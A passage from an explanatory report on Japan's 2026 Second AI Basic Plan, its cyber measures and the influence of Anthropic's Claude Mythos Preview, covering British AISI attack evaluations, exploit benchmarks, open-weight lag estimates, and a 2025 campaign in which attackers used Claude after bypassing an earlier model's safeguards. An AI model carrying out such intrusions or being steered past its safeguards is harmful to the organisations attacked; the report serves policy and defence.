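# Japan's July 2026 revision of its AI Basic Plan and its cyber defence measures

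## The July 2026 decision and the law behind it

Japan's AI Basic Plan sets out what each ministry will do to spread the use of AI, build up a domestic AI industry and limit the harm that AI can cause. The AI Act of 2025 requires the government to draw up such a plan. The Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. On 14 July 2026, it replaced that plan with a revised version, the Second AI Basic Plan, which adds measures against cyberattacks that use AI.

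On Friday 10 July, the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and all other Cabinet members, approved the draft plan at its fifth meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). The Cabinet adopted it on Tuesday 14 July. Jiji Press, in *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*, led with the cyber measures and linked them to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find software flaws on its own. But MLex's summary on the day of adoption, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026), did not mention cyberattacks.

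### The order of December 2025

On 14 July 2026 ministers adopted a finished revision that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had ordered almost seven months earlier, on 19 December 2025. Her order is recorded in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025), the minutes of the Headquarters' third meeting. In the last of her seven closing instructions, she told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, to start carrying out the plan at once and to enrich it further by the summer of 2026. Her reason was the speed at which AI changes. She wanted a roadmap for public and private investment, including investment targets, institutional reform, the training of people and a data strategy. The Cabinet adopted the first plan four days after the meeting.

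Her list did not include cyber defence, but some ministers at the meeting raised related concerns. Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said that attacks using AI were an emerging problem. Jiro Akama, who oversees the police as chair of the National Public Safety Commission, mentioned cases of people using AI to write malicious programs.

Officials then worked through the December list. The Cabinet Office of Japan's April discussion paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), opens with Takaichi's instruction and shows five working groups meeting from 2 February onwards. The groups covered six subjects: investment targets, institutional reform, training, human abilities in an age of AI, data, and a stronger AI Safety Institute. Cyberattacks came up only under the last, in a proposal that the institute track how AI is changing attack and defence and share its findings with other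 parts of government.

On 12 May 2026, Takaichi gave a separate instruction on cybersecurity that did not concern the AI Basic Plan. At an informal meeting of Cabinet members, she told the government to take protective measures as soon as possible because of concern over attacks using Claude Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*). Six days later the government issued Project YATA-Shield, a package against AI-enabled cyber threats, which the drafters of the revised plan took up. Cyber threats therefore shaped part of the plan's content but not its timetable, because Takaichi had already set the date with investment and institutional reform in mind. *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats*, in Computer Weekly, was wrong to treat a revision after only six months as a sign of how fast cyber threats evolve.

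The Cabinet made its decision 25 days after the government released the draft on 19 June. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), noted the draft's emphasis on working with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse. On 23 June a business federation, 新経済連盟 (the Japan Association of New Economy), complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to comment. The federation accepted that the law does not require the government to consult on this plan, but it thought the period far too short for a document with such wide effects and asked for about a month in future. It had made the same complaint about the government's AI guidelines.

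### The AI Act

The AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is formally an act on promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. It grew out of the work of an expert council under the previous prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. On 26 December 2024 the council approved an interim report, which Jiji Press summarised in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The council wanted a stronger command centre for AI policy, a national strategy based in statute, and a legal basis for the government to ask Japanese and foreign companies for information after a serious problem. It argued that too much regulation could stifle innovation, and that binding rules should cover only matters on which companies could not be expected to act by themselves.

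Ishiba asked for a bill and announced that a headquarters of all ministers would follow. The experts completed the report in February 2025, and the government based its bill on it, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Parliament passed the Act in May. Part of it took effect on 4 June 2025 and the rest, including the provisions on the AI Strategic Headquarters, on 1 September. The Headquarters first met on 12 September.

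The Cabinet Office's explanation of the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives two reasons for legislating. Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens worry about the risks. The Act therefore aims both to promote innovation and to respond to risk, and the plan inherits both aims. Cyberattacks were among the risks from the beginning but were given no special priority. In his July 2025 slides, *日本の最新の科学技術政策*, Minoru Kiuchi (城内), then the minister for science and technology policy, listed more sophisticated cyberattacks alongside crime made easier by AI, leaks of confidential data, disinformation, copyright infringement and effects on jobs and education.

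### What kind of document the plan is

The plan's legal basis is Article 18, paragraph 1 of the Act. Civil servants in the Cabinet Office prepare the text, and a panel of outside experts comments on it. The AI Strategic Headquarters then finalizes the draft, and the Cabinet adopts it. The Cabinet's decision commits the ministries, but it is not a statute and imposes no legal duties or penalties on companies.

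In the English translation of *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), every numbered measure ends with a bracket listing the ministries and agencies responsible. Where several share a measure, a double circle (◎) generally marks the one that coordinates the others. The Ministry of Defense, for example, is the only body listed for the use of AI in defence. The longest of the cyber measures lists twelve bodies, ranging from the Financial Services Agency to the ministries of health and transport, with the double circle beside the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the prime minister and the Cabinet. None of the measures includes a budget or a deadline.

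The plan affects companies indirectly, through the subsidies, guidelines, warnings and inspections that ministries use to carry it out. The opening chapter says that organisations must reduce cyber risk under the leadership of their executives, but this is only an appeal. The government says its approach for business as a whole is to encourage "voluntary and proactive steps".

Under the final chapter, the Headquarters is to set benchmarks and monitor progress against them, and the government is to review and revise the plan "as needed, in principle annually". The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) is slightly firmer, with an update every year for the foreseeable future. On that schedule, a third plan is due in about the summer of 2027. A revision within a year is therefore expected and is not in itself a sign of an emergency.

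### Where cyber defence sits

The government groups the measures under four "strategic pillars". There are 80 numbered measures, including two that appear twice.

The first pillar, "Adopt AI", has 18 measures on using AI in central and local government and in fields such as medicine, farming and logistics. About 180,000 state employees already have access to a government system called GENAI. The second and largest pillar, "Create AI", has 26 measures covering data centres, semiconductors, computing power, Japanese-language data and home-grown models. Many of them support what the government calls AI sovereignty, the ability to choose and run AI systems without depending too heavily on any one country or company. The fourth pillar, "Collaborate with AI", has 19 measures on jobs, retraining, schools, intellectual property and who is liable when an AI system causes damage.

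Cyber defence belongs to the third pillar, "Enhance AI Trustworthiness", which is about governance. Its 17 measures include guidelines on citizens' rights, the protection of young users, help for people harmed by AI, techniques for recognising AI-generated content, and diplomacy. Three of the 17 mention cyberattacks or cyber defence, and one of these also covers fraud and terrorism. A fourth, on strengthening the AI Safety Institute, is closely related. The overview's front page mentions cyber defence only in a few words about advancing YATA-Shield, at the end of a line on reviewing laws.

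Counting measures somewhat understates the plan's coverage of cybersecurity, because the longest cyber measure contains about ten separate tasks. The plan also treats cybersecurity as a field in which Japan should use AI, and therefore invest. Even so, the plan is mostly about adoption and industry, and Takaichi's remarks on 10 July had the same emphasis. She mentioned the misuse of AI in cyberattacks once, as an example of a new risk. Most of her statement concerned investment in "vertical AI", systems built for a single industry or task, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Defence and cybersecurity together were one of the three areas in which she wanted investment strategies.

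### The terms behind the cyber measures

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, for instance to read files or take control of a machine. The usual remedy is a patch, a correction from the software's maker. A patch protects only the machines where it is installed, so attackers can keep using an old vulnerability on machines that users haven't updated. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix yet exists, so a defender can only watch the affected system closely, restrict access to it or switch it off.

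Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. The plan's English translation uses the phrase "highly capable frontier AI", while Takaichi used a plainer Japanese phrase meaning "high-performance AI". These models matter for cyber defence because a company can use one to find and fix flaws in its own software, and an attacker can use the same model to find flaws and exploit them.

The plan defines agentic AI as AI that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting, checking the result and revising. If a chatbot explains a vulnerability, a person still has to carry out the attack. The drafters worry that an agentic system could find the vulnerability, build the attack, carry it out and adjust it when it fails, with little human direction at any stage.

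Critical infrastructure operators are the organisations in 15 sectors, including finance, telecommunications and medicine, whose failure would disrupt society. Many are private companies. The government can warn and support them under the plan, but it cannot give them orders through a Cabinet decision.

### Who does what

The AI Strategic Headquarters decides AI policy and follows up on the plan. It has almost no technical staff of its own and relies on its Cabinet Office secretariat, which the revised plan is meant to strengthen. A council of ministries coordinates work below the level of ministers. The Expert Panel on AI Strategy, led by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, provides outside advice. Its members come from universities, law firms and companies such as Sony and the start-up Sakana AI. A senior official of the National Cybersecurity Office attended the panel's 26 June meeting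 as an observer, a week after the draft was released, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回）議事概要* (2026).

Much of the practical work behind the plan's cyber measures runs through a chain of command that the AI Act did not create. The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), which coordinates Japan's cyber defence, is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, the lead body for the plan's main cyber measures. VOI reported in *PM Takaichi's Government Adopts Japan's New Cyber Security Strategy* that the government set up the NCO in July 2025 amid a rise in attacks on its agencies, and that information about threats is meant to flow to it for analysis. Ministers make decisions on cyber defence in a separate body, the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters. It met on 31 July 2026, seventeen days after the adoption of the AI plan, to hear a report on YATA-Shield and approve new standards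 for critical infrastructure. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan, in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部* (2026), recorded three further instructions from Takaichi at that meeting, the first of which was to strengthen the response to advanced AI in government systems and among infrastructure operators.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) evaluates AI models and writes guidance on their safe use. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026). The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is a member of the Expert Panel. The April discussion paper lists four activities for the institute: developing ways to measure AI safety, building its own capacity to test models, collecting and sharing information about AI, and leading international coordination. In December Takaichi had set a goal of 200 staff, to match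 Britain's AI Security Institute.

How far Japan AISI should go into national security was less settled. One working group participant called the question open but thought the institute should confine itself to technical support. The government goes further in the revised plan. It wants the institute to evaluate frontier models proactively, to help deter events that threaten national security, and to collect information on how well AI models perform at cyber tasks.

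## Why the plan was rewritten within seven months

Cyber defence was a minor point in the April discussion paper, but the draft of 19 June included separate measures for it because of Claude Mythos. Claude Mythos did not determine the date of the revision.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Other developers could therefore expect a similar result if they improved those skills in their own models.

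Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that allowed an attacker to crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the flaws in all three by the time of the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic withheld the details until a fix was ready and published only a cryptographic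 hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the model first. Eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to reach the same capabilities soon, and some might be less careful about who used them.

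None of the named partners was Japanese. In mid-May, Japan's three largest banks were still trying to get access, Jiji Press reported in *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

### The British tests

The first outside test mattered a good deal because Anthropic had been describing its own product. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test included "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model had completed any of these before April 2025.

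Exercises like these test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves many steps in sequence, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Going from first reconnaissance to full control of the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

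The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute's staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody defended the network, it lacked common security tools, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

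Mythos Preview had lost its lead by 30 April, when the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a comparable level, according to Sudo (須藤, 2026), in Nikkei's *AI「アラート地獄」に落ちるな*. Two weeks later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. It shortened this to 4.7 months in February, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic has since moved on to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and by October it was offering Mythos 5.1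 to vetted security professionals. Measures written around a single model would have been out of date within weeks, a problem the plan avoids by referring more broadly to "highly capable frontier AI".

### How such a model changes an attack

Many vulnerabilities go undiscovered for years because few people have the skill to spot them. AI models have sharply reduced the skill and time an attacker needs to find one. Models before Mythos Preview had this effect too. In *Claude Mythos preview* (2026), a technical post, Anthropic's researchers said they had used an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to find serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

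The larger advance was in building exploits, the working code that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. In one benchmark based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, according to mythos.one's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*. Cheaper models have since built exploits too. Epoch AI, a research group, lists in *Open-weight models* a report of 29 October 2026 on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's researchers gave the model Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and it turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and the time and expertise needed to turn that knowledge into an exploit now give users less protection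 than before.

One exploit rarely gets attackers to their target. Once inside, they must explore the network, collect login details and move from machine to machine unnoticed. Every organisation's network is different, so this stage has required experienced people. Hayato Sasaki, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, a Japanese centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents, argues that a shortage of such people has limited the number of advanced attacks. In *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (2026), a commentary for the defence ministry's research institute, he is less worried about the flaws found by Mythos than about the automation of this later stage. Attackers had already automated much of the initial break-in before AI came along.

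Sasaki's main example predates Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Human operators picked the targets and approved the spread through each network. Claude did the reconnaissance, tested vulnerabilities, worked out which login details opened which services and sorted the stolen data. It also kept written records of each phase, so one operator could take over from another. Sasaki thinks those records matter because Chinese groups increasingly divide the work, with one team breaking in and another exploiting the access.

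The last change is that failure does less to stop an attacker. When an attempt fails, a human attacker has to work out why, and may run out of time or give up. An agentic system can try again, and the attacker pays only for more computing. Developers measure and charge for this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The British institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on "The Last Ones" and found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The institute's July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that the same number of tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

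On a live network, though, each failure may alert someone. Sasaki points out that a wide campaign also gives defenders more chances to notice it. In 2024 and 2025 attackers targeted thousands of Ivanti network devices, and defenders detected and responded to each wave within a month. He adds that Claude produced false information during the 2025 campaign, which leaves some doubt about how effective the attacks were.

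### Why defenders can gain too, and what decides who gains first

Sudo reported that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search the code of its Firefox browser and on 21 April released a version with 271 vulnerabilities fixed. Anyone who installed that version was safe from attacks on all 271, including any that attackers had already found and kept secret.

Project Glasswing gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can obtain a model as capable as the one defenders have. They are most likely to get it from an open-weight release, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can run such a model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor them or withdraw the copies. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The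 Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The British institute treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, but on the simulated networks it only matched a model from November 2025. The institute warned that the result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

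In a later estimate, published on 16 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. With the same lag, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early October and early November 2026. A wave of attacks hit Japanese organisations at about that time, though the timing alone does not show which models the attackers used. By this estimate, the Japanese government had little time, since open-weight models were less than four months from matching Mythos Preview when the Cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July.

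GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding known vulnerabilities but much lower at building exploits, a difference that a single figure for the lag would miss. On CyberGym, which tests the first skill, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests the second, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. In another exploit test, limited to six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to the model, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

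Because the British results kept improving with more tokens, the writer Drew Breunig argued that defenders must spend more on finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). Town halls and small hospitals cannot spend on the scale that Microsoft or a large bank can, and mostly depend on their suppliers to find the flaws.

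Even a well-funded supplier cannot protect customers who don't install its patches. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while a hospital has to find every affected system, test the patch and choose a time when it can interrupt the service. If AI helps software makers produce many more patches, attackers will also have more published fixes to study, so organisations that are slow to update may be worse off for a while. This is the strongest reason to think attackers will gain first where maintenance is poor. Software makers that search their own code for flaws early should do better.

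By June some observers thought that restricting access to the best models had already lost much of its value. That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger in scale and more sophisticated. Tom Uren agreed in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), arguing that freely available models had closed the gap with restricted ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, was more cautious, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

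### The reaction in Tokyo

Japanese politicians first responded to press reports in mid-April that the US government had discussed the cyber threat with Anthropic and financial institutions. Those reports prompted the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) to draw up an emergency proposal, Masaaki Taira said in the interview *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (Jiji Press, 2026). Taira heads the party's cybersecurity headquarters and was the minister in charge of cybersecurity the year before.

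The financial sector acted before other sectors. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told a forum of regulators, banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange that the threat was "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

Takaichi ordered protective measures on 12 May and gave the job to Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister. He told reporters that Japan had to stop people from abusing Mythos to find weaknesses and break into the country's systems, Jiji Press reported. The relevant ministries were to meet soon afterwards to discuss infrastructure operators and repairing vulnerabilities.

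Taira brought Takaichi the party's proposal on 14 May. She told him that finding vulnerabilities was "a race against time". The LDP headquarters' paper of that date mostly covers matters other than AI, such as the active cyber defence law of 2025, secure cloud systems for government and foreign disinformation. In a two-page annex on AI, the party warned that attacks could become dramatically faster and more numerous, and said forecasts suggested that an open model as good as Mythos might appear within a few months. According to Sudo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on 5 May that Chinese models might catch up in six to twelve months. Epoch AI's October estimate falls at the short end of that range.

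The party wanted the government to begin with finance, because financial firms are closely connected, process transactions in real time and make attractive targets. The government would then extend the same arrangements to other infrastructure, and the NCO would combine the work of all the ministries into one package. The party also wanted the state to have access to Mythos and later models, including previews. Under its proposal, the industry ministry and the NCO would press software makers to find and fix flaws early, the Digital Agency would look after government and local systems, and Japan AISI would evaluate frontier models and write safety guidelines.

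Taira emphasised diplomacy more in the interview. A senior Anthropic official had promised him all the cooperation the company could give, but he thought the risks now extended to diplomacy and security, where a company could not decide alone. He wanted the prime minister's office to work with the White House for this reason. He expected developers to offer their most dangerous models only to trusted partners and was anxious for Japan to be one of them. He accepted that Japan could start without Mythos, because some earlier models could also find vulnerabilities.

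On 18 May, four days after Taira's visit, the government issued Project YATA-Shield. Its five headings on finding and fixing flaws, as given in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, cover the same subjects as the party's, in the same order. The party may not have been the source, because the NCO had been preparing the project since shortly after Anthropic's announcement in April, according to PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*. Politicians and officials had probably been working from shared drafts. Also on 18 May, nine government bodies sent infrastructure operators a joint alert, *AI性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), in which they singled out Mythos Preview as a reason to prepare. A month later, the draft AI Basic Plan included further alerts to operators and inspections of important government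 systems, Computer Weekly reported.

### Old remedies at a faster pace

Some Japanese analysts thought the excitement over Mythos was overdone. The Daiwa Institute of Research, a think tank in the Daiwa Securities group, published the fullest version of this view on 21 May, Sakamoto's *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (坂本, 2026). Sakamoto accepted that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models but noted that OpenAI had a comparable one about a month later. Sakamoto therefore argued that companies should prepare for AI-assisted attacks in general rather than for one product, and that they should carry out the same essential countermeasures as before, but faster and with fewer gaps.

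Sakamoto also collected doubts about Anthropic's account. The company had published details of only a small part of the thousands of flaws, so outsiders could not tell how many were dangerous enough to need a patch. Attackers had already bypassed the safeguards of an earlier Claude model and used it to find flaws and carry out attacks. Some of Mythos Preview's success might also be due to the software around the model, which lets it use tools and act repeatedly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* supports the doubt about earlier models, describing sophisticated cyber capabilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Opus 4.6. But IAPS, a think tank, drew the opposite policy lesson and called for urgent action on the whole trend.

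Sakamoto advised companies to know in advance what software each system contains and which systems to update first, so that they can install a patch quickly when one exists. For a zero-day, Sakamoto suggested that besides restricting or shutting down the system, a company could filter out input aimed at that flaw. Sakamoto knew of no decisive remedy and thought attackers had the relative advantage. Kashiwamura (柏村, 2026) of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか*, likewise warned financial firms against excessive fear, since nobody had shown that Mythos could defeat well-defended systems. Like Sakamoto, Kashiwamura wanted them to respond faster.

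The British institute gave much the same advice when it published its April results, recommending regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and comprehensive logging. The Japanese government similarly asked operators in YATA-Shield to patch promptly, take basic precautions, use several layers of defence and prepare for incidents. Sakamoto and the government therefore disagreed more about how exceptional Mythos was than about what to do.

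The difficulty is responding quickly enough. Sasaki expects more incident reports than officials can process, less time to react to each intrusion, delays while organisations consult one another, and a shortage of specialists. Japan also had too few experienced investigators when ransomware attacks multiplied after 2019. In these attacks, criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. Victims outside the big cities often hired firms that lacked the right skills. AI can speed up some technical work, but people still have to inform customers, answer the press and report to the authorities. Sasaki wants the government to cut those delays by simplifying reporting and encouraging victims and software makers to share what they know sooner.

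## What changed in the text

The first plan, from December 2025, translated as *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025), contains one short measure on cyberattacks and mentions them briefly in two other places. The draft of 19 June 2026, also translated as *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), goes much further and includes inspections of government systems for vulnerabilities. On 14 July ministers adopted the draft's cyber measures almost unchanged.

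| Subject | Plan of 23 December 2025 | Draft of 19 June 2026 | Final text of 14 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled attacks | One measure on cyberattacks, fraud and other crime, led by the police | Police measure extended to terrorism; new measures on Project YATA-Shield and on "cyber response capabilities" | Same measures; the English now says "cyber defense capabilities" |
| Vulnerability inspections | None | Inspect critical systems across the government with "high-performance AI" | Same, with "highly capable frontier AI" |
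| Japan AISI | Double the staff immediately, with Britain's institute (about 200 people) as the benchmark | Expand the staff, with no figure; evaluate the cyber performance of AI models | Same as the draft |
| Review of the AI Act | None; studies of AI misuse under Article 16 of the Act | Review the Act "proactively and continuously" | Same as the draft |

### From a police matter to a task for the whole government

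The December measure put the National Police Agency in charge of responding to cyberattacks that use AI, alongside fraud and other crimes. Elsewhere the government called such attacks an emerging challenge and promised "appropriate measures, including establishing necessary frameworks", without saying what those would be. It did not mention software vulnerabilities.

By June, officials were describing the threat more strongly. In the draft's governance section, they wrote that cyber threats were already "materializing", citing autonomous AI attacks that discover unknown vulnerabilities. In the opening chapter, however, they treated an attack run by agentic AI as a possibility that worried people. Both passages are in the final text, so the plan is inconsistent about whether such attacks have already happened. The 2025 campaign in which attackers used Claude falls between the two descriptions,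 because human operators still made the main decisions.

The government also dropped the goal of doubling Japan AISI's staff, the one figure that could have served as a target. In June it promised only to "expand staffing" by recruiting people with technical expertise. Kimi Onoda, the AI strategy minister, had said in April that work on enlarging the institute was under way, but the plan does not give the number of people hired or still needed.

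The new approach to the AI Act could be a bigger change than any of the cyber measures. In December the government planned to use the Act as it stood, by conducting studies under Article 16. Six months later it made the Act itself subject to review, partly because more capable AI had arrived. A review need not lead to an amendment, and the revised AI Basic Plan does not name any provision to change.

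### The four cyber items

The final translation from Japan's Cabinet Office lists the cyber measures as items (iv) to (vii) of ten under "Realizing responsible agile governance", in Chapter 3, Section 3.

Item (iv) widens the old police measure to cover terrorism, including attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives. The National Police Agency still leads, and the Cabinet Secretariat has joined the communications ministry in supporting it. The only specific action is to improve the authorities' ability to deal with AI-related cyber incidents.

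Item (v), led by the Cabinet Secretariat, contains most of the new policy. Officials are to:

- warn critical infrastructure operators to strengthen their defences;
- start work in fields such as finance and extend it to others;
- support the training of specialists;
- inspect critical government systems with frontier AI;
- work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers;
- warn software makers to find and fix vulnerabilities early;
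- have Japan AISI collect information on the cyber performance of AI models and evaluate it;
- develop AI that is better at finding and correcting vulnerabilities.

These eight tasks appear in the Japanese drafts of both 19 June and 10 July. The English versions add two more, on responding within government information systems and on strengthening cyber capabilities with AI. The final English version also mentions the inspections twice in one sentence.

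Item (vi) is a single sentence in which the government pledges to keep strengthening its cyber defence capabilities and to make more use of frontier AI to do so. The Cabinet Secretariat also leads this item. It adds no tasks to those in item (v), but it commits the government to continuing after carrying out the YATA-Shield package.

The Cabinet Office leads item (vii), which covers Japan AISI, with the communications and industry ministries. The institute is to become able to evaluate AI models, trace what they have done, share information in a crisis, and test technical controls such as guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from carrying out harmful requests. The government also wants a mechanism for feeding the institute's results into rules, guidelines and the work of ministries.

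The four items have no measurable target and, like the plan's other measures, no deadline or budget. Most of their verbs, such as "promote", "strengthen", "advance" and "support", describe a direction but no end point, so nobody could show that the government had failed to "continuously strengthen" something. "Issue alerts" and "proceed with" inspections are easier to check, because an outsider can ask whether an alert went out or an inspection took place, but one alert or a handful of inspected systems would satisfy the wording.

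The government had also begun some of these tasks before the Cabinet adopted them. It sent its alert to infrastructure operators on 18 May. On 26 June the National Cybersecurity Office told the Expert Panel on AI Strategy that work on vulnerabilities in important government systems had started, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Item (v) therefore partly records work already under way, and its main effect is to put that work in a plan that the government must follow up each year.

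### "Responsible agile governance"

The phrase "agile governance" is new in the 2026 text, but the idea is partly older, since "agile response" was already one of the first plan's three principles. Agile governance means that a government makes rules for a fast-changing technology, watches how they work and keeps revising them. In the new version, the government compares its approach to a "perpetual beta", which is software that its makers release early and never declare finished.

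The drafters did not define "responsible", but they divided the government's approach into three kinds of response, which they want to combine:

- **Institutional responses** are changes to laws, guidelines and the way officials apply them. Besides the review of the AI Act, the government wants to gather information about AI incidents and technical trends at the AI Strategic Headquarters. Ministries would use it to review their own rules, and would do so voluntarily.
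- **Technical responses** are controls that developers build into AI systems, standards for those controls, and tests against the standards. Japan AISI's work belongs here.
- **Organisational management responses** are what companies and public bodies do internally. They are to follow technical developments and incidents, teach their staff about AI and make clear who is responsible for what.

According to the revised plan, the government cannot make AI trustworthy just by operating its own systems, because the technology moves too fast and others hold much of the information. This argument makes sense for cybersecurity, where a company knows its own network far better than any ministry does. But the approach leaves a good deal to the voluntary efforts of companies and ministries, including those least able to make them.

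The plan calls for organisations to reduce cyber risk under the leadership of their executives, make active use of frontier AI, and find and correct vulnerabilities faster. Executives matter because a security team usually cannot decide by itself to shut down a service for an urgent patch or to replace an old system. The plan does not specify what leadership would involve, such as a board member responsible for security or a minimum level of spending. In the English version, organisations "must" take these steps, but the Japanese sentence has no word for "must" and simply states what will be done.

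This request probably came from the cybersecurity officials. When the National Cybersecurity Office summarised the 18 May alert for the panel, it listed executive leadership first, followed by basic security measures and preparation for the faster discovery and repair of vulnerabilities.

### The April panel and the party's white paper

The Expert Panel began its full discussion of the revision on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model does not appear in the minutes of that meeting, where most members talked about investment, data, training and human abilities.

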